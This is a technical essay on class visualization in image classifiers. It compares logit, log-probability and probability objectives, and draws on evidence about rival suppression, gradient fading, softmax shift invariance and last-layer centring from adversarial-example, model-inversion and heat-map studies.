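The evolved images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* may show this crowding. In the more successful version of that random-mutation experiment, a small evolving network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence over five runs was 88.11%, and most classes had high-confidence images. The clearest exception was classes 157 to 286, which contain the dogs and cats.

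The researchers' two explanations, that the network trained heavily on dogs and cats and that its classes include many similar breeds, can both be true. Heavy training would make the network overfit less to its photographs of these animals, and so make it harder to fool. Larger datasets might help prevent fooling images if the cause is heavy training, and datasets with more classes might help if the cause is similar breeds.

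The paper also reports that the images evolved within one run for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog, which fits the crowding explanation. The network evidently responds to some of the same patterns for related classes. But one similar class is not enough to keep the confidence low. In a network trained on handwritten digits, evolution repeatedly produced similar patterns for 3 and 8 and still reached 99.99% confidence for both. Crowding would require many similar classes, or classes that are hard to separate with the patterns available to the search.

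Recomputing the softmax without the other dog and cat logits, for images evolved for a dog class, could help to tell the explanations apart. If crowding kept the confidence low, it should rise to about the level of other classes. If the network is hard to fool about dogs, the target's logit should also be low compared with those of unrelated classes, and removing the other dog and cat logits should change little. The paper does not report such a test.

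Evolved images that reached high confidence often contained little of the class. The researchers note that an image needs to contain only features that distinguish a class, not everything typical of it. Their starfish image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and their baseball image has red stitching on white. So a few distinctive features can also produce a high probability, whether or not the rival classes' logits fall. The final probability does not show whether it became high because of such features or because rival logits fell.

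### Recording the two terms

The split of the log-probability provides a way to find out. While the optimizer runs, one can record the target's logit and the LogSumExp at every step. Between any two steps,

change in log p_c = change in z_c − change in LogSumExp(z)

The gain comes from more evidence for the class if the logit rises while the LogSumExp stays about the same, and from lower logits for other classes if the LogSumExp falls while the class logit hardly moves. In the example at the start of the section, the logit contributes −2 to the change in log probability and the LogSumExp contributes +4. These two numbers can be compared between images only if the logits keep the same zero point, because adding a constant to every logit changes both terms without changing the probability.

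The LogSumExp includes the target's logit, so once the target has most of the probability, the two terms rise together and their difference barely changes, even if the logits of the other classes are still falling. It therefore helps to record the LogSumExp of the other classes alone, R = log(sum_{j≠c} exp(z_j)). The target's logit minus R equals the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), which has no upper limit. In the example, R falls from 4.05 to −1.69, which adds 5.74 to the log-odds. The target's logit falls by 2, so the log-odds rise by 3.74 overall.

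The record can also identify the rivals responsible. For a small step, the change in log p_c is approximately

(1 − p_c)·(change in z_c) − sum_{j≠c} p_j·(change in z_j)

Each rival class has its own term, so one can list the classes whose decline contributed most and look for what disappeared from the image at the same time. In the cow example, removing the grass lowers the horse and sheep logits by 1 each, but the horse's decline at first contributes almost three times as much as the sheep's because the horse has a higher probability.

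The same measurements are also needed from a run that maximizes the logit, with the same starting image and prior, because rival logits can fall in that run too as the image comes to look less like the other classes. If R falls much further in the probability run than in the logit run, and the target's logit rises much less, that would support the explanation Simonyan and colleagues gave in 2013. It would also fit the possibility that Zhu and Cangelosi describe, in which a high probability comes from a small sum over the rivals. If neither the target's logit nor R has moved much by the end of the probability run, the optimizer has not suppressed the rivals either, and the poor picture needs another explanation.

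## Is rival suppression the real cause of the poorer images?

Replacing the logit with the probability brings the rival classes into the objective, but it also has two other effects. The gradient becomes very small at some stages of the run, so the optimizer may make little progress. And because a probability cannot exceed 1, an image penalty that suited the logit may be too strong. Either effect could make the image worse even if no rival's logit fell. Simonyan and colleagues considered only the rival classes when they explained their poor images in 2013.

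The explanations predict different things about a run in which one records the target's logit and R, the LogSumExp of the rival classes' logits.

| Explanation | What the record should show | What should improve the images |
|---|---|---|
| The optimizer suppresses the rivals | R falls, while the target's logit rises little or even falls | Giving the rivals less weight, or none |
| The gradient is too short at the start | Neither changes much, and the probability stays low | Longer steps, or the log-probability |
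| The gradient fades once the class is certain | The target's logit stops rising when the probability nears 1 | An objective that does not level off |
| The penalty outweighs the reward | The image stays close to its starting point | A weaker penalty |

### The length of the gradient

The gradients of the log-odds, the log-probability and the probability all point along Wang and Wang's direction, D = ∇z_c − sum_{s≠c} α_s∇z_s. The gradient is D for the log-odds, (1 − p_c)D for log p_c, and p_c(1 − p_c)D for p_c. If D has length 1, the gradients have the following lengths.

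| Probability so far | Gradient of the log-odds | Gradient of log p_c | Gradient of p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.000999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

An ImageNet classifier with no preference gives each class a probability of 0.001, and at that point the gradient of p_c is only a thousandth as long as that of log p_c. If each step is a small fixed multiple of the gradient and D stays the same, raising p_c from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 128 times as many steps when the target is p_c as when it is log p_c. A run of a few hundred steps on p_c could end before the image had changed visibly.

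The 2016 supplement to *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, by Nguyen and colleagues, suggests that the poor results from using the probability's gradient "may have been due to ill-conditioned optimization" rather than to the logits of other classes, because the gradient goes to zero when the probability does. An optimization problem is ill-conditioned if no single step size suits all of it. The supplement describes the log-probability as well-behaved, perhaps because its gradient includes the logit's gradient without multiplying it by p_c. Since log p_c depends on the other classes' logits just as p_c does, its good behaviour would count against the 2013 explanation that rival suppression causes the poorer images. But the experiments used a powerful image generator as the prior, so their good results do not show how log p_c would do with a weak one.

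In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that they had tried the same remedy and found it no better than using the raw probability. They describe it as using the LogSumExp of the logits, which researchers on adversarial examples do to avoid the difficulty of optimizing through the softmax. They presumably mean z_c − LogSumExp(z), which is log p_c, since the LogSumExp alone does not single out a class.

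### Why the two reports can both be right

Whether log p_c improves on p_c depends on the optimizer. If every step has the same length, or uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, the length of the gradient makes no difference. Without a penalty, p_c and log p_c then produce the same sequence of images from the same starting image. Adam, a very common optimizer, behaves almost this way because it divides each pixel's recent average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size.

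So if Olah and colleagues used Adam or something like it, the two forms should have given similar images, as they did. That result would then not count against the diagnosis of Nguyen and colleagues for runs with plain gradient steps. But it would rule out a small starting gradient as the reason Olah and colleagues' probability images looked worse than their logit images. The reason would have to be either the direction of the gradient, which depends on the rival classes, or something that happens after the class probability gets close to 1.

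A small starting gradient could still explain the poorer 2013 images, since Simonyan and colleagues did not report how high the probability rose. But an optimizer can get past a slow start with large enough steps or enough of them. In the 2014 fooling experiments, gradient ascent on the raw softmax output reached a probability of 99.99%.

Tan's results with 3D shapes fit the diagnosis badly. Tan expected the log-probability to do best for the same reason as Nguyen and colleagues, which is that its gradient includes the logit's gradient without the extra factor. The log-probability did give the most varied and realistic shapes, but far more of them missed their intended class than with the raw probability. For any given shape, the gradient of log p_c is at least as large as that of p_c. If Tan used the same guidance strength for both, the log-probability's extra misses cannot be due to a gradient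 that was too small.

### The reward against the penalty

Rescaling the steps does not help if the objective also contains a penalty, because the penalty is added before the rescaling. The step at each point then depends on how large the class target's gradient is relative to the penalty's.

Suppose an image can change in only one way, and each unit of change adds 1 to the target's logit without changing its rivals' logits. The target's probability starts at 0.001, and the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the total change. The optimizer stops where the gradients of the reward and the penalty are equal.

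| Objective | Total change when the optimizer stops | Probability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 50 | Almost exactly 1 |
| Log-probability | 8.5 | 0.83 |
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.00105 |

With the same penalty, the image optimized for the logit changes about a thousand times as much as the one optimized for the probability. The probability objective has a much better solution than the one the optimizer finds, with a change of about 8.2 and a probability of 0.79. The optimizer does not reach it because, for much of the way there, the penalty's gradient is larger than the probability's.

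This explanation is an inference from the form of the objective, not a reported result. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* comes closest to reporting it. It describes the images that maximize log p_c minus an L2 penalty as mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places, although the classifier responds to them strongly. But it attributes the greyness to the penalty, which favours images near zero, and logit images with an L2 penalty could be grey for the same reason.

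The inference applies best to the 2013 experiment, which used an L2 penalty. It does not apply to priors that subtract nothing from the reward, such as random shifts or a Fourier parameterization. If Olah and colleagues used those priors in their comparison, a penalty cannot have caused the difference they saw.

### When the class is already certain

As p_c approaches 1, the gradient of log p_c shrinks as badly as that of p_c. Under the same assumptions as before, when log p_c is maximized, raising p_c from 0.5 to 0.99 takes about 13 times as many steps as raising it from 0.001 to 0.5, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about 114 times as many as that first stretch. The target class's logit therefore tends to level off. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that, for adversarial examples, the logits could not exceed a certain value with cross-entropy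 loss (−log p_c) but could with a loss based on logits.

A logit has no upper bound, so an optimizer can keep raising it by repeating the same feature. Suppose each patch of shiny green skin adds 3 to the "bell pepper" logit and nothing to the others, and the probability starts at 0.001. Four patches raise the probability to 0.994. A fifth adds another 3 to the logit but only 0.006 to the log-probability.

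In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe "bell pepper" images with pieces of pepper scattered all over them. They suggest this may come from optimizing pixels directly, because adding local features is easier than drawing one coherent pepper. An objective without a ceiling, such as a logit, would encourage the same thing. A few fragments may be enough for the classifier to identify the object but not for a person, so the extra copies could make a logit image easier to recognize but less natural. Whether that makes the image better or worse depends on the viewer's purpose.

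Heat maps show an extreme case of fading. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 that classifies a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The GradCAM map of the logit highlights the animal, but the map of the probability does not. In another photograph, which contains a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for the cat wrongly highlights the dog, while the probability map correctly highlights the cat. The paper proposes using the sum of the logit and the log probability, z_c + log p_c. When the class is nearly certain, the gradient of this sum is almost the same as the logit's gradient. At lower probabilities, the logits of rival classes also affect it. The map of the sum highlighted the correct animal in both photographs.

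Rounding can turn a fading gradient into stronger rival suppression than the formulas suggest. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) shows that when the log-odds exceed a limit set by the numerical precision, about 16.6 for ordinary 32-bit numbers, standard software rounds the gradient for the target's logit to exactly zero, while the gradients for the rivals' logits remain above zero. In exact arithmetic, raising the target's logit always has as much weight as lowering all the others combined. After the rounding, only lowering the others is left, and an optimizer that rescales its steps would keep lowering them at full speed.

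### The evidence from adversarial examples

Few people have measured how the choice of objective affects class visualizations, but researchers on targeted adversarial examples have compared the same two objectives many times. They usually measure transfer by making images on one network and counting how many a second network also assigns to the chosen class. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) replaced cross-entropy with the loss −z_c, so the optimizer maximized the logit.

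| Starting image | Network used, and network tested | Success with cross-entropy | Success with the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, with small changes only | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 42.6% | 72.5% |
| Random noise, with no limit on changes | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 69.3% | 84.1% |
| Random noise, with no limit on changes | ResNet-50, VGG-16 | 54.1% | 74.2% |
| Uniform grey, with small changes only | VGG-16 for both | 20.1% | 65.9% |

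The runs from noise are very close to class visualization. Zhao and colleagues made 4,000 images for randomly chosen classes and found that they partly resembled their classes. In the runs from grey, they made one faint pattern per class and added it to 1,000 photographs to see how many the network would assign to that class. They also showed patterns from the two losses together and judged that the logit loss's patterns looked more like the class.

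The gap between cross-entropy and the logit opened late in the optimization. On photographs, transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, cross-entropy succeeded 26.9% of the time after 20 steps and the logit 29.3%, but after 100 steps the figures were 39.4% and 63.3%. This timing suggests that the problem starts once the class's probability is close to 1, and Zhao and colleagues blamed the vanishing gradient, as *S⁴ST* (2024) did later. But their optimizer used only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a smaller gradient did not shorten its steps. The steps under cross-entropy must therefore have pointed in a less useful direction, and, rounding aside, the cross-entropy gradient differs in direction from the logit gradient only because of the rival classes.

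*Logit Margin Matters* tracks the logits of the target class and its two strongest rivals, averaged over 50 images generated using ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, all three rose rapidly in the first few steps. The target's lead over the rivals levelled off at around 10, and then all the logits fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its lead kept growing, and the rivals' logits rose considerably too.

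The early rise is the opposite of what Simonyan and colleagues feared, since the target won while its strongest rivals were also gaining. The later fall resembles suppression, because the target's logit dropped while its probability hardly changed. But by then the probability had almost no room left to rise, so suppression could not have raised it much. A lead of 10 is below the point where rounding removes the target's gradient, so rounding was probably not the main cause.

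Another experiment in the same paper varied how the rivals share their weight. It divided all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy. A high temperature slows the levelling-off and also spreads the weight more evenly. If one rival's logit is 10 above those of 998 equal others, it has 95.7% of the rivals' weight at T = 1, but only 0.7% at T = 5. At very high temperatures the rivals' contributions nearly cancel, and the direction becomes that of the logit. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the success rates after 300 steps were:

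| Loss | Success |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 100 | 72.3% |
| Logit | 71.8% |

The best result came from a loss that included the rivals, so including them was not harmful in itself. The harm seems to have come from putting nearly all the weight on one or two of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that another well-known loss, which subtracts the strongest rival's logit from the target's, did consistently worse than the target's logit alone. However, the best temperature depends on the network. For images made on VGG-16 and tested on DenseNet-121, T = 5 gave 7.8%, compared with 13.9% for the logit and 14.5% for T = 50.

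Strong rivals may hurt transfer between networks for a reason that need not affect visual quality. Two networks can confuse the target with different classes, so removing the features of one network's strongest rival may not help with the other network. Changes that matter to only one network might also look like noise to people, but these experiments did not test that.

### The evidence from reconstructed faces

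Model inversion is even closer to class visualization. It tries to reconstruct what the members of a class looked like in the training data. The class is typically one person, and the method searches for a generator input that produces a face the network classifies as that person. Researchers measure success by whether a separately trained classifier recognizes the person.

In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) revived the 2013 argument. They wrote that cross-entropy can fall because the rivals' total shrinks, and that features that merely distinguish Simon from Peter and David need not be close to those of Simon's photographs. They changed three existing methods to use the logit as their target. *MIBench* tested a fourth method.

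| Method and network | Success with cross-entropy | Success with the logit |
|---|---|---|
| GMI, IR152 | 30.6% | 78.5% |
| KEDMI, IR152 | 80.5% | 92.5% |
| VMI, ResNet-34 | 60.0% | 68.3% |
| PPA, ResNet-152 (*MIBench*) | 76.9% | 88.6% |
| PPA, with three more networks (*MIBench*) | 94.6% | 94.5% |

For the first three methods, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues changed more than the loss. They also added a term that keeps the image's features near typical values estimated from public photographs, because an optimizer can raise a logit just by making all the features larger. The cross-entropy loss had no such term, so the added term may explain some of the improvement.

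*MIBench* (2024) tests both the plain logit and a max-margin loss, which subtracts the strongest rival's logit from the target's. The gradient of the max-margin loss does not fade as the probability approaches 1. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) introduced this loss to model inversion because the gradient of cross-entropy tends to vanish as the run goes on. In *MIBench*, the max-margin loss succeeded 81.2% of the time, 4.3 percentage points more than cross-entropy. Removing the rival term to leave the plain logit added another 7.4 points. This split is rough because it comes from one network and the reported spreads are two to three points, but it suggests that both the fading gradient and the rival term contribute.

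The method in *MIBench* used Adam, which compensates for much of the gradient's fading but not all of it. With the usual settings, Adam scales its steps by a running average of gradient size over about the last 1,000 steps. If the gradient shrinks quickly as the classifier becomes certain of the class, the average still includes the larger earlier values, so the steps shrink too.

The gap disappeared when the image was also optimized for three additional networks, trained to imitate the first. Either explanation could account for this. Four networks may take longer to reach high confidence, so the gradient lasts longer, and changes that lower the logits of the strongest rival classes in one network may not work on the other three. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tie, 87.7% against 88.1%, when they made images on several networks and tested them on a similar one. When the tested network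 had a different design from all the others, the logit again did clearly better.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The gradients of the logit and the probability differ in direction and in how their length changes during the run. Two further objectives would separate these differences.

| | Length does not depend on p_c | Length fades near 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals left out | ∇z_c (the logit) | p_c(1 − p_c)∇z_c |
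| Rivals included | D (the log-odds) | p_c(1 − p_c)D (the probability) |

One can follow p_c(1 − p_c)∇z_c by computing the logit's gradient and multiplying it by the current value of p_c(1 − p_c). All four runs should use the same classifier, starting images, step multiplier and number of steps, with random shifts as the prior and no penalty. The calculations need enough precision to avoid the rounding problem. People who don't know which objective produced an image would then try to name its class.

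Rival suppression is the cause if the log-odds images are as hard to name as the probability images and the images from the shortened logit gradient are as easy to name as the logit images. The opposite result would mean that the length of the gradient is the cause. As a check, the runs can be repeated with steps of a fixed length, which should make the two objectives in each row of the table produce identical images. The classes should include some with one very similar rival and some with none, since suppression should do the most harm where a single rival is strong.

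Testing the role of the penalty requires a separate experiment that optimizes the logit and the probability with an L2 penalty, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013. Researchers would run both objectives with the same λ, and also with λ adjusted for each objective until the images are equally far from the average photograph. If the probability images are worse only when λ is shared, the penalty may have caused the poorer images that Simonyan and colleagues saw.

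## What can a logit visualization get wrong about a class?

Maximizing the logit worked better than maximizing the log-probability in most of the experiments on adversarial examples and reconstructed faces. But a high logit can mislead about what the classifier associates with a class. The cross-entropy loss doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, so some of what raises the cow logit may raise every other logit equally, without affecting whether the classifier answers "cow". An image that greatly raises the cow logit may raise the horse logit even more.

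### A shift that leaves every probability unchanged

Let g(x) be any function that gives one number for each image x, and add that number to all of the image's logits, so that z'_j = z_j + g(x). The probability of class c is then

p'_c = exp(z_c + g(x)) / sum_j exp(z_j + g(x)) = exp(g(x))·exp(z_c) / (exp(g(x))·sum_j exp(z_j)) = p_c

The factor exp(g(x)) cancels whatever its value, so the shift can differ from one image to the next. This property is called the shift invariance of the softmax. The original and shifted classifiers give the same probabilities for every possible image, and therefore the same answers and training loss.

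Their logit gradients can still differ, because ∇z'_c = ∇z_c + ∇g and ∇g can be anything. The gradient of the log-probability does not change:

(∇z_c + ∇g) − sum_j p_j(∇z_j + ∇g) = ∇z_c − sum_j p_j∇z_j

The two ∇g terms cancel because the probabilities sum to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

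This can matter a lot, as in the classifier of cows, horses and sheep. Adding the same number to all three classes' grass weights shifts every logit by that number times the amount of grass. The photograph again has 2 for horns and hide and 1 for grass.

| Added to every grass weight | Cow weights (horns and hide, grass) | Logits (cow, horse, sheep) | Cow probability | Effect of maximizing the cow logit |
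|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | Adds some grass |
| −1 | 1, −0.5 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.665 | Removes grass |
| +2 | 1, 2.5 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.665 | Adds more grass than cow |

An optimizer that maximizes the log-probability of the cow class moves the image in the same direction for all three classifiers, towards more horns and hide and less grass. Someone who looked only at the logit visualizations would think the three classifiers were very different.

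Lerma and Lucas point out that two equally good training runs could differ in how much a feature raises all the logits together. They argue that the probabilities are a classifier's real outputs, because the usual loss compares only the probabilities with the correct labels, even when the software takes logits as input.

Researchers have made such shifts in real networks and studied the effect on heat maps. A gradient-based heat map uses the gradient at a single photograph, while a class visualization follows the gradient for hundreds of steps. GradCAM, used in several of the experiments above, works on the activation maps from a convolutional layer near the end of the network. Each map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. GradCAM takes the gradient of the class's score with respect to each map and averages it over all positions to get that map's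 weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results, and usually sets negative values to zero to keep only the regions that favour the class.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered so that every logit also depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. On a photograph with a soccer ball, the alteration badly distorted the GradCAM map of the logit but left the map of the probability unchanged.

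*How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) compared two last layers on the same frozen network. The layers differed only in that one had the same list of numbers added to every class's weights, so their predictions were identical. The paper explained the class "bighorn" in a grid of photographs of different classes, using a method that passes the logit back through the network layer by layer. The method placed 65.7% of the positive evidence on the correct photograph with one last layer and 11.9% with the other.

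Heat maps can change in more ways than logits can without affecting the probabilities. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, study HiResCAM, a relative of GradCAM that multiplies gradients and activations position by position. If the last layer has no bias terms, the values in a class's map add up to its logit. They prove that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a 7 by 7 map, all 49 numbers in that grid can be chosen freely, so the apparent evidence for a class could lie anywhere in the photograph.

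Someone could use the same freedom to disguise a classifier. If g(x) were large for pictures of teapots, the logit visualization of every class could resemble a teapot, even though the classifier's answers would not change. Using the probability as the target would prevent this trick, but it does not make gradients reliable in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that networks with the same losses can have quite different loss gradients.

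### Building the class or suppressing its rivals

Shift invariance also affects the dispute about rival suppression. In the earlier example, the target's probability rose from 0.114 to 0.844 while all three logits fell. Suppose g is zero for the first image and has one of the following values for the second.

| Shift on the second image | Target logit | Stronger rival's logit | Weaker rival's logit |
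|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 → 0 | 4 → −2 | 1 → −3 |
| 4 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| 6 | 2 → 6 | 4 → 4 | 1 → 3 |

The probabilities are the same in every row. With no shift, the optimizer seems to have suppressed the rivals' logits while also lowering the target's. With a shift of 6, it seems to have raised the target's logit without lowering any rival's. The probabilities cannot show which description is right because they determine only the differences between logits. In every row, the target gains 4 relative to the stronger rival and 2 relative to the weaker one.

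If we record the target's logit and the LogSumExp of its rivals during a run, the result depends on the network's zero point, so another network with identical probabilities could give the opposite result. Simonyan and colleagues' objection to the probability relies on the assumption that a drop in a score is meaningful by itself.

### Why training often centres the logits

That assumption is better founded than shift invariance suggests, at least for networks trained in the traditional way. The following derivation shows why.

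1. Take a training photograph with features h. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights w_j is (p_j − t_j)h, where t_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others.
2. Both the p_j and the t_j sum to 1, so the sum of these gradients over all classes is (1 − 1)h = 0.
3. Plain gradient descent subtracts the same multiple of the gradient for every class. Each update changes the individual weights but not their mean over the classes, w̄.
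4. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. With step size η and decay strength δ, it multiplies w̄ by 1 − ηδ each time, so after t steps w̄ is (1 − ηδ)^t times its initial value.
5. The average logit of an image is w̄·h + b̄, where b̄ is the mean of the constants. As w̄ approaches zero, the average logit approaches b̄ for every image, and its gradient with respect to the pixels disappears.

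In such a network, the gradient of the cow logit is nearly the same as the gradient of the difference between the cow logit and the average logit. A rise in the cow logit then means that it has risen relative to the average. Even without weight decay, the mean of the classes' weight vectors usually starts small. If the initial weights of 1,000 classes are random and independent, the mean vector is only about 3% as long as a typical class's weight vector.

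In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive the same result from the symmetry of the softmax. Adding the same number to every class's weight for one feature does not change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on a small version of ImageNet with several strengths of weight decay, and the sums of the last layer's weights followed the predicted exponential curves almost exactly. The decay can be slow, though momentum can speed it up. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0001, plain gradient descent takes about 69,000 steps to halve the mean.

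The derivation fails for adaptive optimizers such as Adam, because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. Suppose three classes each have a weight for the same feature, and the gradients of those weights are −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to zero. If the optimizer rescales them all to the same size, they become −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1, so the update changes the mean of the three weights.

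*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how close the last layer's weights come to summing to zero over all classes. Its measure is the squared length of that sum, so zero means perfect centring. The results below are for a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing in ten classes. SGDW and AdamW apply weight decay directly to the weights, while ordinary SGD (gradient descent on small batches of images) and Adam include it in the gradient.

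| Optimizer | Value after training | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | Down by more than 99.5% |
| SGDW | 0.55 | Down by 68.9% |
| Adam | 0.34 | Down by 80.6% |
| AdamW | 5.33 | Up to about three times the initial value |

They prove that the measure shrinks exponentially to zero with both SGD and SGDW, so in the SGDW network it was still falling but had not yet fallen far. For a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the sign of each gradient, they prove that the measure does not go to zero and ends up larger with more classes or weaker weight decay. AdamW is also the usual optimizer for vision transformers, and their preliminary tests on these models mostly agree with the other results.

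A classifier's accuracy does not reveal whether its last layer is poorly centred. When Zhao, Cheng and their co-workers changed the optimizer from AdamW to Adam in small steps, the centring improved steadily while the validation accuracy hardly changed. Their figures do not show how much poor centring would alter a class visualization, which depends on how large the mean's effect is compared with that of the class's own weights.

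Language models have the same kind of last layer, with a word or piece of a word in place of each class. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) shows that the gradients of this layer's weights also sum to zero, and treats SGD and Adam separately because their updates differ. According to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Adam can make the mean weights and the mean logit drift throughout training. Common and rare words have gradients of very different sizes, so Adam rescales them differently. An image classifier trained on very unequal numbers of photographs per class might drift for the same reason.

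A different loss can remove the freedom. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so a logit of 0 always means 50%, whatever the other logits are. Gairola and colleagues trained last layers with each loss on the same frozen networks. For four networks pretrained without class labels, binary cross-entropy raised the share of positive evidence on the correct photograph by 18 to 40 percentage points, for example from 52% to 92% for DINO. They suspected that shift invariance explained the difference. But binary cross-entropy also penalizes a last layer whenever a feature raises the logits of wrong classes, which alone would make the maps more specific. GradCAM maps did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

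Subtracting w̄ from every class's weights centres a trained network without changing its probabilities. If a logit visualization made after centring looks noticeably different from the original, the original depended on a zero point that the training data had not determined.

For the cow classifier, the mean weights are 0.167 for horns and hide and 0.833 for grass. Subtracting them changes the cow weights to 0.833 and −0.333, so even maximizing the cow logit would now remove grass. The subtraction works so well here because there are only three classes and all of them respond to grass. In ImageNet, suppose that fur adds 1 to the logits of the 130 dog and cat classes and nothing to the other 870. The mean weight for fur is then 0.13, and centring lowers a dog's weight for it only from 1 to 0.87. The logit visualization of a dog breed would still be full of fur, which doesn't distinguish the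 breed from other dogs.

This agrees with the experiments of Wang and Wang and their replication by Eriksson and colleagues, in which subtracting the plain average of the rivals' gradients from the target's gradient made little difference. If the logits are centred in a network with 1,000 classes, the rivals' average logit is −1/999 of the target's, so subtracting it doesn't change the gradient's direction.

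### When a rival's logit rises more

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of two similar-looking African antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. An image that maximizes the hartebeest logit is likely to raise the impala logit strongly as well, and may even raise it higher. The image may then fail to show what distinguishes a hartebeest. They therefore prefer selective images, and note that neuroscientists also look for stimuli that excite one cell and not others.

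Depending on the last layer's weights, maximizing one class's logit can raise another class's logit even more. Suppose a classifier has one feature for a fawn coat and one for sharply bent horns. The hartebeest weights are 2 and 1, and the impala weights are 3 and −0.5. Maximizing the hartebeest logit moves the features in the direction of the hartebeest weights, adding two units of coat for every unit of horns. Each such step raises the hartebeest logit by 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, but the impala logit by 2×3 − 1×0.5 = 5.5. If the two logits started out equal, the classifier would now predict "impala" over "hartebeest".

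Adding the target's weights w_c to the features raises the target's logit by w_c·w_c and rival r's logit by w_r·w_c. The rival gains more if w_r·w_c is larger than w_c·w_c, which requires its weights to be longer than the target's and to point in a similar direction. If all classes had weights of equal length that pointed in different directions, the target would always gain most. But the optimizer changes pixels and may be unable to move the features in exactly this direction, so a similar class could overtake the target even if the weights have equal length.

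In theory, training pushes the weights towards neural collapse, an idealized end state in which all classes have weights of the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle. Maximizing one class's logit would then put it ahead of every other class by the same margin, and the hartebeest would be no closer to the impala than to a teapot. But when Zhao, Cheng and their co-workers studied neural collapse, the symmetry was never perfect in their nearly 3,900 main training runs, which used data sets of only ten classes. Perfect symmetry seems even less likely in a classifier with 1,000 classes that include 130 dogs and cats.

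Nguyen and colleagues do not say how often logit images fail to be selective. Some of their 2016 "grocery store" images failed, but other classifiers recognized many of the MACO images, which were also optimized only for the logit, so the problem is far from universal. Where those classifiers predicted a different class, the cause may have been a poor image rather than a similar competing class.

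### Heat maps before and after the softmax

Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the evidence in a photograph, make it easy to see the effect of subtracting rival classes' scores. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* replaces each patch of a photograph in turn with plausible alternatives and records how the output changes. A patch counts as evidence for a class if replacing it lowers that class's score.

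AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes for a photograph of an elephant were all kinds of elephant. Their maps looked much the same before the softmax, because the same parts of the animal are evidence for all three. After the softmax, the maps differed and showed that the ears decided between the three classes. The maps of similar dog breeds followed the same pattern. Another network, GoogLeNet, treated large parts of the face in a photograph of a tabby cat as evidence against "tabby cat" and an ear as strong evidence for it. The paper suggests that the face looked more like another cat class.

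*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) tested a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The method masks the photograph with each activation map, runs the masked photograph through the network, and weights the map by the score of the chosen class. The network classified the photograph as a dog, and the dog's map was correct whether the scores were logits or softmax probabilities. The cat's map highlighted both animals with logits but only the cat with softmax probabilities, even though the cat was the less probable class. Wang and colleagues thought that logits from separate runs could not be compared reliably because their overall level can vary, which would be the kind of shift described above.

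It is unclear what this example demonstrates. The algorithm printed in *Score-CAM* applies the softmax to the scores of the activation maps, not to the scores of the classes. If that algorithm produced the cat's map, the improvement did not come from subtracting rival classes.

GradCAM maps of the same pair of animals show a similar contrast, and there the reason is clear. According to a theorem in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, the GradCAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the logit maps:

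E_c(probability) = p_c · sum_{k≠c} p_k(E_c − E_k)

Here E_c and E_k are the logit maps of the target and of another class, before GradCAM sets negative values to zero. The proof uses the earlier formula for the gradient of p_c, rearranged as p_c · sum_{k≠c} p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k). GradCAM only averages the gradient, multiplies it by fixed activation maps and adds up the results, so a sum of gradients gives the corresponding sum of maps.

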